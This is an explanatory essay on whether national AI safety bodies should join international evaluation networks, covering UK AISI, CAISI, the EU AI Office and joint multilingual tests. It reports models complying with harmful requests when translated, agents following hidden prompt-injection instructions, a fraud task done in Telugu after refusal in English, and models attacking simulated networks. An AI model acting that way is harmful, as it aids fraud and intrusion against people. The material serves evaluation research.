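# Should national AI safety bodies join international evaluation and standards networks?

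## National AI safety bodies and their choice between acting alone and cooperating

A national AI safety body is a public body that tests advanced AI models or sets guidance for them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley AI safety summit, and Japan followed in February 2024. The British body, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The American one, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The European Union gave similar work to the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models under the AI Act.

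These bodies mostly study frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) described the British, American and Japanese bodies as small technical institutions with three functions: research, standards and cooperation. A technical standard is a published specification for how to build, test or manage something, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it. All three functions involve evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what a determined user can make it do.

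People in most countries use the same few AI models. Each national body therefore has to choose between testing them alone and sharing the work with counterparts abroad. Sharing the work means accepting some of the counterparts' methods and perhaps some of their conclusions.

### One evaluation, from access to result

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and once they are public anyone can run and alter the model. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published their findings on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

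Kimi K3 was already public, so the testers needed no early access, but the way it was hosted limited them to a selection of their cyber tests. One was ExploitBench, in which a model must turn each of 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking as of June. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, which the best models managed on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

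The other test used a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten attempts, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

From this, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model was far behind the frontier but could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. They cautioned that the evidence was limited because the simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate route to the goal. The model's overall cyber score also had a wide margin of error because it rested on ExploitBench alone. The two bodies left it to others to act on the finding and did not order Moonshot to do anything.

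### Which bodies can compel a developer

Testing a model before its release is harder because an outside evaluator needs permission to test it, known as pre-release access. UK AISI gets this access through voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. UK AISI has no statutory power, as the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights pointed out in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. A House of Commons committee has proposed keeping UK AISI without statutory power and creating a separate regulator that could delay or prohibit a model's deployment, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. UK AISI would supply the regulator with technical evidence.

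Similarly, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to design a scheme under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model. The order explicitly states that the scheme creates no mandatory licence, as MeriTalk reported in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

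The EU AI Office is the exception. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). Evaluations can extend to source code, according to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). The Office first used its powers in late August, when it sent developers binding requests for information. Some concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the information is insufficient, the Office can then evaluate a model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

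Some bodies may be better off without such powers. Araujo and colleagues thought that lacking them had helped the early institutes stay small, hire experts and avoid political fights. The institutes still had some leverage, since a company that refused a government tester might expect a law to follow. That leverage is hard to measure and depends on the company believing that a law is likely.

### The range of options

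A body that acts alone builds its own tests, negotiates its own access to AI models and is not accountable to anyone abroad. Few bodies have the resources to do this. Japan's institute had announced by 2024 that it would not do research and development, and it planned to use evaluations developed by other institutes.

A bilateral agreement commits two bodies to cooperate on terms they write themselves. In April 2024, the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research, model access and staff. UK AISI signed an agreement with its Australian counterpart in May 2026 and published a joint statement with Germany that June.

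In a network that shares methods, members develop common ways of testing, but none has to act on the results. The main example is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten members and was founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

Reliance goes a step further, in that an authority gives weight to another's assessment but still makes, and answers for, its own decision. A government tester in a third country would be relying on UK AISI and CAISI if it read their Kimi K3 findings, checked that the work was competent and then advised its own ministers partly on that basis.

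Under mutual recognition, an authority agrees to accept another's approval, wholly or largely, in place of its own. Aircraft and medicines regulators can do this because they issue approvals. UK AISI and CAISI publish findings rather than approvals, so mutual recognition between them would currently have little to apply to.

The last option is a common authority, to which states hand over some decisions. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever have called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to regulate the most capable AI. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that this is premature because AI changes too fast and governments' interests differ too much. They argue that several overlapping forums can adapt sooner, and that if one fails, the others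 can carry on. This is a decent argument against a single authority, but it doesn't settle how tightly two or ten national bodies should bind themselves to one another.

### Two halves of autonomy

A national AI safety body's autonomy has two parts. Legal authority is the right to make the final decision, and capacity to judge is having the staff, tools, access and evidence to reach its own decision. Governments tend to treat the two as one thing, which a body keeps by staying out of international networks and loses by joining.

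A body can have strong legal powers but little technical capacity, or the reverse. The EU AI Office gained the power to issue fines in August 2026, when its evaluation unit had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). UK AISI can't fine anyone, but according to Transformer it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. In the documents they published with their mid-2026 models, OpenAI and Anthropic credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none.

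A safety body's tests can also become outdated within a year, leaving it with its legal powers but much less knowledge of what it is deciding. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, UK AISI warned that simulated networks without defences would soon be too easy to tell the strongest models apart. Three months later Kimi K3 completed the same network once. By December UK AISI had a much harder one, built with the security company SpecterOps, and two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, as Help Net Security reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models' safeguards were off, and a router error gave them a better starting position than the testers intended.

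Joining a network has different effects on how well a national body understands AI models and how much it can decide for itself. A small body that joins a network for sharing methods gets tests and colleagues it could not afford alone, and keeps its full right to decide. If a treaty instead gave it developers' confidential test data on condition that it accept the members' joint verdict, it would understand the models better but decide less for itself.

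A body can also make the opposite trade, keeping its legal powers but losing the technical ability to use them. This happens more slowly and is easier to miss. For example, a body might rely on its partner's results for five years because they are good and free, while its own testers leave or move to other work. If it then wants to disagree with the partner, it still has the legal power to do so but no staff who can rerun the test.

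### Sovereignty as taking part

The general case for joining is older than AI safety bodies. In *The New Sovereignty*, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that most states can now exercise their sovereignty only by taking part in international regimes. They saw sovereignty more as an ability to act with others than as a right to be left alone. In their view, international agreements and organisations reach so far into each country's economy and politics that a state that stays out is still affected by them but has no say in them.

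Slaughter, in *A New World Order*, applied the idea to the parts of a state. Regulators, judges and legislators deal directly with their foreign counterparts, and she proposed that each institution should hold some sovereignty of its own, along with duties. She sorted the networks these officials form into those that exchange information, those that help members enforce their laws, and those that harmonise rules.

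Such networks have no means of coercion. Slaughter argues that they don't need any, because their members have coercive powers at home. Officials persuade one another abroad, then use their ordinary powers to act on what they have come to believe. This works for a securities regulator but fits most AI safety bodies badly, because an official at UK AISI or CAISI who is convinced by a colleague abroad must still convince a developer or a minister at home.

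In Slaughter's examples, strong regulators also tended to persuade weaker ones to adopt their rules. The US Securities and Exchange Commission trained hundreds of foreign regulators and used its cooperation agreements to spread American securities law. It generally asked partners that lacked the necessary powers to obtain legislation granting them. But regulators who learn another country's method can still reach different conclusions. European competition officials largely accepted American principles, yet the European Commission later blocked a merger between two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell. Slaughter calls this pattern informed divergence, in which a regulator knows the other model well and departs from it for reasons it can state. She did not claim to have measured any of this, and said she could only generalise from clusters of examples.

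### What talk can settle and what it cannot

Pierre-Hugues Verdier, a scholar of international law, thought this too hopeful. In *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*, a summary of his reply on the law blog Opinio Juris, he argues that regulators cannot pursue the best global policy for its own sake because domestic law and politics tie them to domestic interests. When a standard would help some countries and hurt others, they negotiate as rivals. They also lack the authority to accept a loss in banking, for example, in exchange for a gain in fisheries, as a foreign ministry might. So they weaken the standard, or powerful states impose their own. Each regulator then faces domestic pressure to apply the standard loosely, and the network can neither monitor nor enforce it.

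Verdier examined networks of banking, securities and competition regulators and found that they worked well where members' interests converged, for instance in pursuing securities fraud across developed markets or in cutting delays when several countries review one merger. They worked badly with offshore financial centres, many of which attract business because their rules are weak.

Two small games show the difference. In the first, two bodies must each pick a test protocol, A or B. Each wants results that the other can use, but Body 1 has built its tools around A and Body 2 around B. The first number in each cell is Body 1's payoff.

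| | Body 2 picks A | Body 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Body 1 picks A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Body 1 picks B | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If the two bodies talk and agree on A, neither gains by switching to B alone. Body 2 would have preferred to agree on B, but if it switched alone it would get 0 instead of 2. Body 1 would get 0 instead of 3 if it did the same, so nobody has to enforce the agreement.

If the two bodies don't talk, each has to guess which protocol the other will choose. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each picks its own favourite 60% of the time, so they match only 48% of the time and each expects a payoff of 1.2. If they agree on a protocol, even the body that gives way gets 2. Talking doesn't determine which body gives way, but the stronger one will probably get its protocol, much as the securities regulators Slaughter describes got theirs.

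In the second game, the two bodies choose between strict and lax rules for developers. A country with lax rules attracts business from a strict neighbour, but both countries suffer if they both choose lax rules.

| | Body 2 is strict | Body 2 is lax |
|---|---|---|
| Body 1 is strict | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Body 1 is lax | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Body 2 is strict, Body 1 gets 3 by being strict and 4 by being lax. If Body 2 is lax, Body 1 gets 0 by being strict and 1 by being lax. Body 1 therefore gets 1 more by being lax whatever Body 2 does, and the same holds for Body 2. So both end up lax and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by both being strict. Even if they sincerely promise to be strict, each still gains 1 by breaking the promise.

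A penalty would change this if its expected size were more than 1. If partners catch a lax body only one time in four, the penalty has to exceed 4. Repeated dealings can also keep both bodies strict. If each body stays strict until the other lapses and is lax from then on, a lapse gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round. Both then stay strict as long as each values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. But this assumes that each can see what the other did, and Verdier's complaint is partly that networks can't monitor their members. A network whose members repeated one another's tests could at least expose careless evaluations, even if it had no power to punish them.

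Most of what AI safety bodies now do together looks like the first game, because they compare test methods and mostly don't write rules that a lax government might loosen. The second game appears in a smaller form. A body that needs a developer's consent may be tempted to soften a finding to keep its access, and Araujo and colleagues report that critics were already worried in 2024 that closeness to industry would harm the institutes' impartiality. The temptation is larger for the EU AI Office, which has rules to enforce.

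David Zaring, who defends networks with reservations, accepted much of this. In his *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*, also on Opinio Juris, he argued that coordinating for mutual benefit is not a failure, since every contract rests on mutual benefit too. He added that specialists may spot chances to coordinate that diplomats at a summit would miss. He also thought a fair comparison should recognize that treaties and world courts fail too, and that bodies with nearly every state as a member have often become slow and inactive. But he conceded that the financial regulators' networks had done almost nothing in the financial crisis then under way, while the G20 governments led the response.

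Zaring seems right about the first game and Verdier about the second, so a national body should ask which one its problem resembles before joining. If the problem is incompatible tests, a network will probably help. If the body fears that another country will regulate its own developers leniently to attract investment, a network limited to discussion won't protect it.

### Sharing the cost of tests

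Money is the plainest thing to be gained from coordination. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that a test suite costs 10 to build and that n members split the bill equally. Each partner also costs a member 0.5 in meetings, translation and arguments over method. A member then pays

10/n + 0.5(n − 1).

| Members | Share of the suite | Coordination | Total per member |
|---|---|---|---|
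| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 10 |

Each member's burden falls by 4.5 when a group grows from one member to two, and is lowest in a group of four or five. With ten members, the size of the International Network, the burden on each is the same as in a group of two. With twenty, it is no lower than when acting alone.

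The best size depends on the 0.5, which is invented. A secretariat that deals with each member once would cut it, and members who distrust each other would raise it. The formula also treats all partners as equally valuable, but one with excellent testers may be worth more than five without them.

It is roughly right on one point, that most of the cost comes from building a suite. In UK AISI's December test, the median successful run of the cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Astra, cost $168, according to Help Net Security. Designing a simulated company with three separate security domains, and having the National Cyber Security Centre help review it, presumably cost much more.

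A body can also get some tools without joining a network. UK AISI released its testing software, Inspect, to the public in April 2024, and any government may use it. But the owner of a private test has good reason to show it only to partners it trusts, because a developer that saw the test could train a model to pass it, making the test less useful.

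## The International Network and its joint tests

The International Network is a practical trial of this kind of cost-sharing. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They held their founding meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. One member coordinates the network, and in 2026 that is the UK. One or more members lead each joint test, and the others supply translators, graders or analysts.

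In December 2025 the Network replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science". The official reason, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, is that members had refocused on the science behind evaluations. Politics may also have played a part, since the British and American institutes had both removed "safety" from their own names earlier that year. Still, the new name fits the members' joint tests, in which they were mainly trying to learn how to test and treated the models' scores as secondary.

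The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for the founding meeting, covering general knowledge, several languages and the model's tendency to make up facts. For the next exercise, members agreed on their prompts for the hacking tests beforehand and all used UK AISI's Inspect software. This made the results quicker to review than the pilot's, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

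### Two chatbots in ten languages

Singapore and Japan led the second exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025. It tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how members tested two models with public weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

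The English set had 699 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its instructions or safeguards. Members produced more than 6,000 translated prompts, although some languages, such as Cantonese and Farsi, got only part of the set. Singapore ran both models in all ten languages. A third model, the judge, marked each response as acceptable or unacceptable, and people fluent in the language then marked the same responses.

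Human graders rated an average of 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. The models mostly did slightly worse in other languages than in English, and jailbreaking was their weakest category. For example, graders looked at 127 jailbreaking attempts where the models had responded differently in Korean and English. Of these, 98 worked only in Korean and 29 only in English.

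The judge was less reliable than these averages suggest. It disagreed with people on 18.9% of the Japanese responses, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. Usually the model had given a warning followed by harmful advice, and the judge accepted the response because of the warning. The judge could also be inconsistent between languages. It rejected a Farsi ballad about a man with an Afghan name who defends his town with illegal ammunition, but accepted the English version, in which the man is called Caleb.

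Japan published enough detail to show how this affects a score. Its graders found 81 of one model's 400 responses to a set of Japanese prompts unacceptable. The automatic judge rejected 41 of these and accepted the other 40. It therefore rated about 90% of the responses acceptable, while the graders rated about 80% acceptable. The judge never rejected a response that the graders had accepted, so a body that relied on its marks alone would have thought the model safer than it was. The real gap may be larger, since the graders could see the judge's marks while they worked.

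Translation also caused problems. One English prompt asked a model to "forge" someone's handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy", which made the request sound much more innocent. Another prompt asked for the text of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* to test whether a model would infringe copyright. Canada's Cantonese grader pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so a model that supplied the text there would not have infringed it.

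Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests, with the same settings but a slightly different computing environment, to see whether the testing site affected the results. Repeated runs in English and Japanese were similar enough for Singapore to rely on a single run per language. But Vij and colleagues don't compare the two countries' scores with Singapore's, so the exercise gives no figure for how much scores differ between sites.

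Graders sometimes disagreed. A French grader and an English one read similar answers about how a rogue agent could disable copyright protection, and only the French grader thought the answer was detailed enough to use. South Korea's four reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds on a second reading. Even so, members traced more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the models' answers.

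The UK led a separate set of hacking tests on Mistral Large. The tests used Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking tasks, and 13,000 prompts from an internal French benchmark. The model had ten attempts at each task and prompt. Japan and South Korea translated the material. The Network's summary includes lessons about method from these tests but no scores.

### Agents, fraud and leaked data

By mid-2025 the members had moved on to testing agents, models that use tools such as e-mail or file search to carry out a task in several steps. They published a summary of this third exercise that July. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

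Singapore led the part on fraud and leaked data. It gave two agents, a large closed model and a smaller one with public weights, 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The languages now included Hindi but no longer Cantonese or Malay. In some tasks, the user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, an innocent request leads the agent to a file or web page containing a hidden malicious instruction, known as a prompt injection. The remaining tasks are innocent but easy to handle carelessly. For example, a user asks the agent to post tweets from a file, and one tweet contains a password.

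The larger model passed an average of about 46% of the tasks and the smaller one about 23%. These rates are far below those for the chatbots, but they don't measure danger alone, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or couldn't use the tools. About 30% of the innocent tasks in English failed in execution.

Conversely, an agent sometimes looked safe because it was incompetent. In Farsi, both agents often started a harmful task but failed to finish it. Canada's team, which graded the Farsi responses, expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. A government that saw only the pass rate could easily miss this.

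One joint result needed both Kenya's knowledge of local fraud and Canada's Telugu speakers. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks, including one in which the agent poses as customer service for Safaricom, a Kenyan phone company, and sends a customer a fake link for changing a mobile-money PIN. Both agents refused this task in English but complied when given the Canadian team's Telugu translation.

Members used two judge models this time. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the models disagreed with human graders on an average of about 23% and 28% of the tasks, and they were more lenient than people in most languages. In one task, the user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judge models treated the request as innocent.

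The human marks have a weakness too, because each language other than English had graders from only one country. On the 13 fraud tasks with a hidden instruction, Kenya's graders passed the larger model on all 13 in Kiswahili, Japan's on three in Japanese and Australia's on one in Mandarin. The exercise can't show whether the model is much safer in Kiswahili or Kenya's graders read the rules more generously.

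The English results suggest that differences between graders explain part of the variation in scores. Japan, Australia and South Korea all checked Singapore's English marks, yet the smaller model passes 28% of the innocent English tasks in Japan's section of the report and 12% in Australia's. There were only 25 such tasks, so the gap is four tasks, and the graders may have disagreed about attempts that failed for technical reasons. But 16 points is large compared with English's overall lead of about five points over the average for all languages. If every team first graded the same 50 English responses, the Network could measure how strict each team is and adjust the scores accordingly.

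Some members improved the method while testing. France noticed that the instructions for the judge models made them work out the type of each task, which the testers already knew, so it wrote simpler instructions and tried them on another model. South Korea ran the larger agent five times at each of 11 randomness settings and found no significant effect on safety. It also found that larger models generally passed more often, with one exception in the fraud tasks that it could not explain.

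### Hacking tests and the effect of small choices

UK AISI led the hacking part of the third exercise. It, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open models, labelled E and F, on Cybench and Intercode, an easier set of 79 tasks. In each task, the agent has to find a hidden string of text, for example by breaking a code. The three sites agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt, and each then changed some of the settings. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the logs. As in the language tests, the published results are sorted by model and setting, so they don't show how closely the three sites agreed.

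With the standard prompt, Model E succeeded in about 67% of its attempts at Intercode and 10% at Cybench, while Model F managed about 56% and 8%. Doubling the token limit to 5 million added almost no successes. Model E tended to repeat itself until it ran out of tokens, and Model F tended to give up.

The testers also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. As they raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by 39%, while Model F's changed little. Seah and colleagues suspect that two other settings explain the difference. The testers had used them to make Model F ignore unlikely words, but not Model E, so the same temperature made Model E's output much more erratic. A second laboratory that copied the temperature but not the other two settings could get a quite different score without knowing why.

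This finding also shows that many reviewers can miss a mistake. Seah and colleagues' list of key findings and the July 2025 summary both reverse the models, with Model F declining and Model E unaffected. The detailed results consistently show that Model E declined, so somebody probably swapped the labels, and nobody in the nine participating teams corrected them before the full version came out in January 2026.

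Another small error was in the test itself, where the instructions for one Intercode task called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py". This caused four of an agent's ten attempts to fail. One such error can move the average over 79 tasks by only half a percentage point, but similar faults were common. A keyword search found signs of a fault in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. A better agent could have worked around many of these faults, so the scores may be too low.

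The number of attempts can matter far more than any of this. Suppose that an agent has a 30% chance of solving a task each time it tries, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − 0.7^k.

| Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 10 | 97% |

One country could therefore report 30% and another 97% for the same agent on the same task, and both would be right. The joint test shows that this is a realistic worry. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks in only some of its ten attempts. All 45 count as solved if one success is enough, but none do if the agent has to succeed every time. The choice of rule therefore changes the score by 57 percentage points for the same model, tasks and logs.

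Which rule is better depends on the question. A criminal can usually try again, so for misuse it matters whether an agent succeeds even once in ten tries. A company giving an agent routine work needs to know how often it fails. A minister comparing a British score with a Japanese one needs to know that both institutes used the same rule, which is the clearest reason for common methods.

### Whether the United States took part

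Published accounts of American participation differ. Vij and colleagues list nine participants in the February 2025 language tests, and the United States is not among them. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists the same nine. But the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in its summary from that month, credits the United States with input and analysis in the hacking tests. These accounts are consistent if American staff worked on the hacking tests but not the language tests.

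For the third exercise, Seah and colleagues again list nine participants, not including the United States. Japan AISI's web page refers to ten participating countries, but the published list doesn't support that number. The testers did use a version of Cybench and accompanying agents that CAISI had written. So the United States seems to have helped with the analysis in February 2025 and, by July, to have contributed code instead.

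### From joint tests to written guidance

In 2026 the Network turned to writing down what its members agree on. UK AISI published a list of these points in February, based largely on discussions at a meeting in San Diego. The members agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, and describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work. Evaluators should also state how uncertain the results are, check transcripts for errors, explain the main findings in words a policymaker can follow, and consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures.

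Few evaluators would object to any of this. Members had not agreed on whether a test needs a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to harm, what to do first when money is short, how much to publish, how flexible a standard report template should be, or how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it.

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that individual members had published papers on three of these questions by July, when the Network met in Seoul. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems and Canada about what to publish. France's paper on limited resources has the most practical advice. It recommends that evaluators first ask which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then run a cheap test to see whether a more expensive one is worthwhile. These papers give their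 authors' views, and the Network as a whole has not adopted them.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science adopted its first best-practice guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in Seoul. The guidance builds on a draft from the American standards agency NIST and is meant for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for businesses and governments. It covers tests that a computer can grade, mostly those that measure what a model can do.

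The Network advises evaluators to define exactly what they want to measure and then check that the test measures it. To make results comparable, it says all evaluators should grade by the same criteria. But identical prompts and settings are not always fair, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. An evaluator who wants to know the most that each model can do may have to give them different prompts. The temperature results support this, since one setting affected Models E and F so differently.

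Elicitation means finding the prompts and settings that bring out a model's real ability. The guidance warns against adjusting prompts on the questions used for the final score, which would be like letting a student practise on the exam paper. It recommends that evaluators try out ideas on two to five questions, use 70–80% of the set for adjustments, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score.

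This is sound for a large test but awkward for a small one. Cybench has 40 tasks, so 20–30% is 8 to 12 tasks, and each would be worth between 8 and 12.5 percentage points. The Network acknowledges in a footnote that the number of questions matters more than the percentage, but doesn't say what to do when there are too few.

The advice on logging is the most directly useful to a national body that wants to check another's work. Evaluators should record all the model's inputs and outputs, the model's version, the company that hosted it, the exact version of the test code and all the settings. They should also keep the logs of any judge model and compare a sample of its scores with human scores. With these records, a second body could find a wrong file name or an overlooked setting without rerunning the whole test.

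The guidance on token limits already goes beyond the joint tests. It cites UK AISI research in which larger token budgets raised success rates on hacking tasks. The 2025 finding that extra tokens hardly helped was probably true only of fairly weak agents, as Seah and colleagues had warned it might be.

The guidance doesn't cover how to build a new test or interpret the results. It also excludes tests of agents and safeguards, and studies of whether a model helps people do harm. Most of what UK AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3 would fall outside it. The Network has agreed on the easier part of the subject first and plans to deal with agents next. Each member still decides which risks to test for, how bad a result must be to cause concern, and what to tell its government.

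### What membership is worth

The clearest gain from joining is in testing across languages. In the third exercise, two agents each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, producing 2,808 results to grade. At an illustrative five minutes per result, grading them all would take 234 hours and require fluent speakers of all nine languages. A member that grades one language spends 26 hours and gets the results for all nine. It also has to translate the tasks and tools and join the discussions about method, which may well take longer than the grading.

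The tests took considerable effort. Vij and colleagues list 46 contributors, and Seah and colleagues list 70. Many presumably worked on the project only part-time, and some came from research agencies rather than safety institutes, but these are large numbers for bodies that may have only a few dozen technical staff. Time was also short. In the hacking tests, the models took so long to finish the tasks that the testers could try only two changes to the prompts and two to the tools.

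Members also used the joint tests to check their own methods, and they acted on some of what they learned. After the second exercise, Japan suggested that human graders should not see the judge model's marks, and in the third exercise Singapore kept those marks out of the graders' main worksheet. Members also added a second judge model and more detailed categories for the human marks. But the language tests still relied on a single run, although Vij and colleagues had recommended several, and translation mistakes still caused tools to fail.

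Members get these gains without giving up any legal authority, since the Network can't make them adopt a method or act on a result. It doesn't certify models either, and it said in February 2025 that nobody should read its results as a judgement on whether a model was safe or fit for release. The exercises also don't show members using the Network to obtain models before release. The models it has named were already public, and it hasn't named the others. A body that needs early access to a frontier model has to get it another way.

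It is harder to assess how joint tests affect a member's own capacity to judge. Kenya's team wrote new tasks, graded agents in Kiswahili and helped to analyse hacking logs, experience that a small body would struggle to get alone. But in the language tests, Singapore ran the models and most of the other members graded the output. A member that only grades will become good at spotting bad answers but may never learn to set up a test. If it wants to be able to disagree with its partners, it should sometimes run a test itself, as Japan and Australia did in the second exercise.

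The Network also depends heavily on whichever member takes the lead. In the previous section's illustrative figures, a test suite costs 10 and each partner a member deals with costs it 0.5. If nine participants all deal with one another, each pays about 5.1. If the other eight deal only with the lead, they each pay about 1.6, while the lead still pays about 5.1. Singapore did much of this extra work in the language tests, and the UK did in the hacking tests. A small permanent secretariat, funded by all ten members, could take over the scheduling, the grading guides and the checks that every site has used the same settings. It would cost more than relying on volunteers, but the joint tests would no longer depend on Singapore and the UK volunteering.

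## Access to unreleased models: Britain, the EU and Claude Mythos

Britain got its early access to frontier models by dealing directly with developers and with Washington, outside the International Network. Its dealings with Washington are formally based on an agreement of 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's summary of the terms, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the British and American institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, explore staff exchanges and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They also intended to share information about all their work, as far as national laws and contracts allowed.

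The condition about contracts is important because a developer that lends a model to one institute can forbid that institute by contract from telling the other what it found. In the published summary, neither government promises to give the other access to unreleased models or not to obstruct that access.

The two institutes soon moved from testing a public model to testing unreleased ones. In autumn 2024 they both tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October, and OpenAI's o1 before its release in December. This arrangement depended on the developers' consent. Each institute ran its own tests in biology, hacking and software development, and with the Claude model they also tried to get past its safeguards. They published a joint report on each model two to four weeks after its release, so the two governments could compare findings before the public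 saw them.

### Spring 2026: Britain tests Mythos and the EU negotiates

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it from the public because it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous. It gave the model to partners in its Project Glasswing programme so they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* counts 12 American technology companies in the inner circle and another 40 organisations that Anthropic did not name. UK AISI also tested the model and published its findings the following week.

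Politico asked officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about Mythos. Only Germany's agency said it was talking to Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. The EU AI Office was also in regular contact with Anthropic, but a question about whether it had access to Mythos went unanswered.

A month later, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic and still had no access to Mythos, as Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Meanwhile, OpenAI was sharing its own hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with the AI Office and with European businesses and governments. The AI Office had the same staff and legal powers in both cases, so the difference must lie with the two developers or with what the US government allowed each to do. Anthropic wanted to give Mythos to more users, but the US government opposed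 this on security grounds.

Nobody has confirmed why Anthropic chose UK AISI over the EU. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested to Schaefer that the company wanted only the best outside testers, with little risk of leaks and little bureaucracy. The figures in The Decoder fit this guess. UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff and had tested at least 16 models, three of them before launch. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in all, but the previous autumn it had struggled to hire and some senior posts were empty.

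Another suggestion was that EU law did not yet apply. Laura Caroli, who worked on drafting the AI Act, said the EU was on the sidelines because Anthropic had not put Mythos on the market. But under the EU's guidelines, even a developer's internal use can count as placing a model on the market, for example if that use is essential to a service it provides in the EU. In any case, the AI Office had no power to demand access until August.

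### The June export directive

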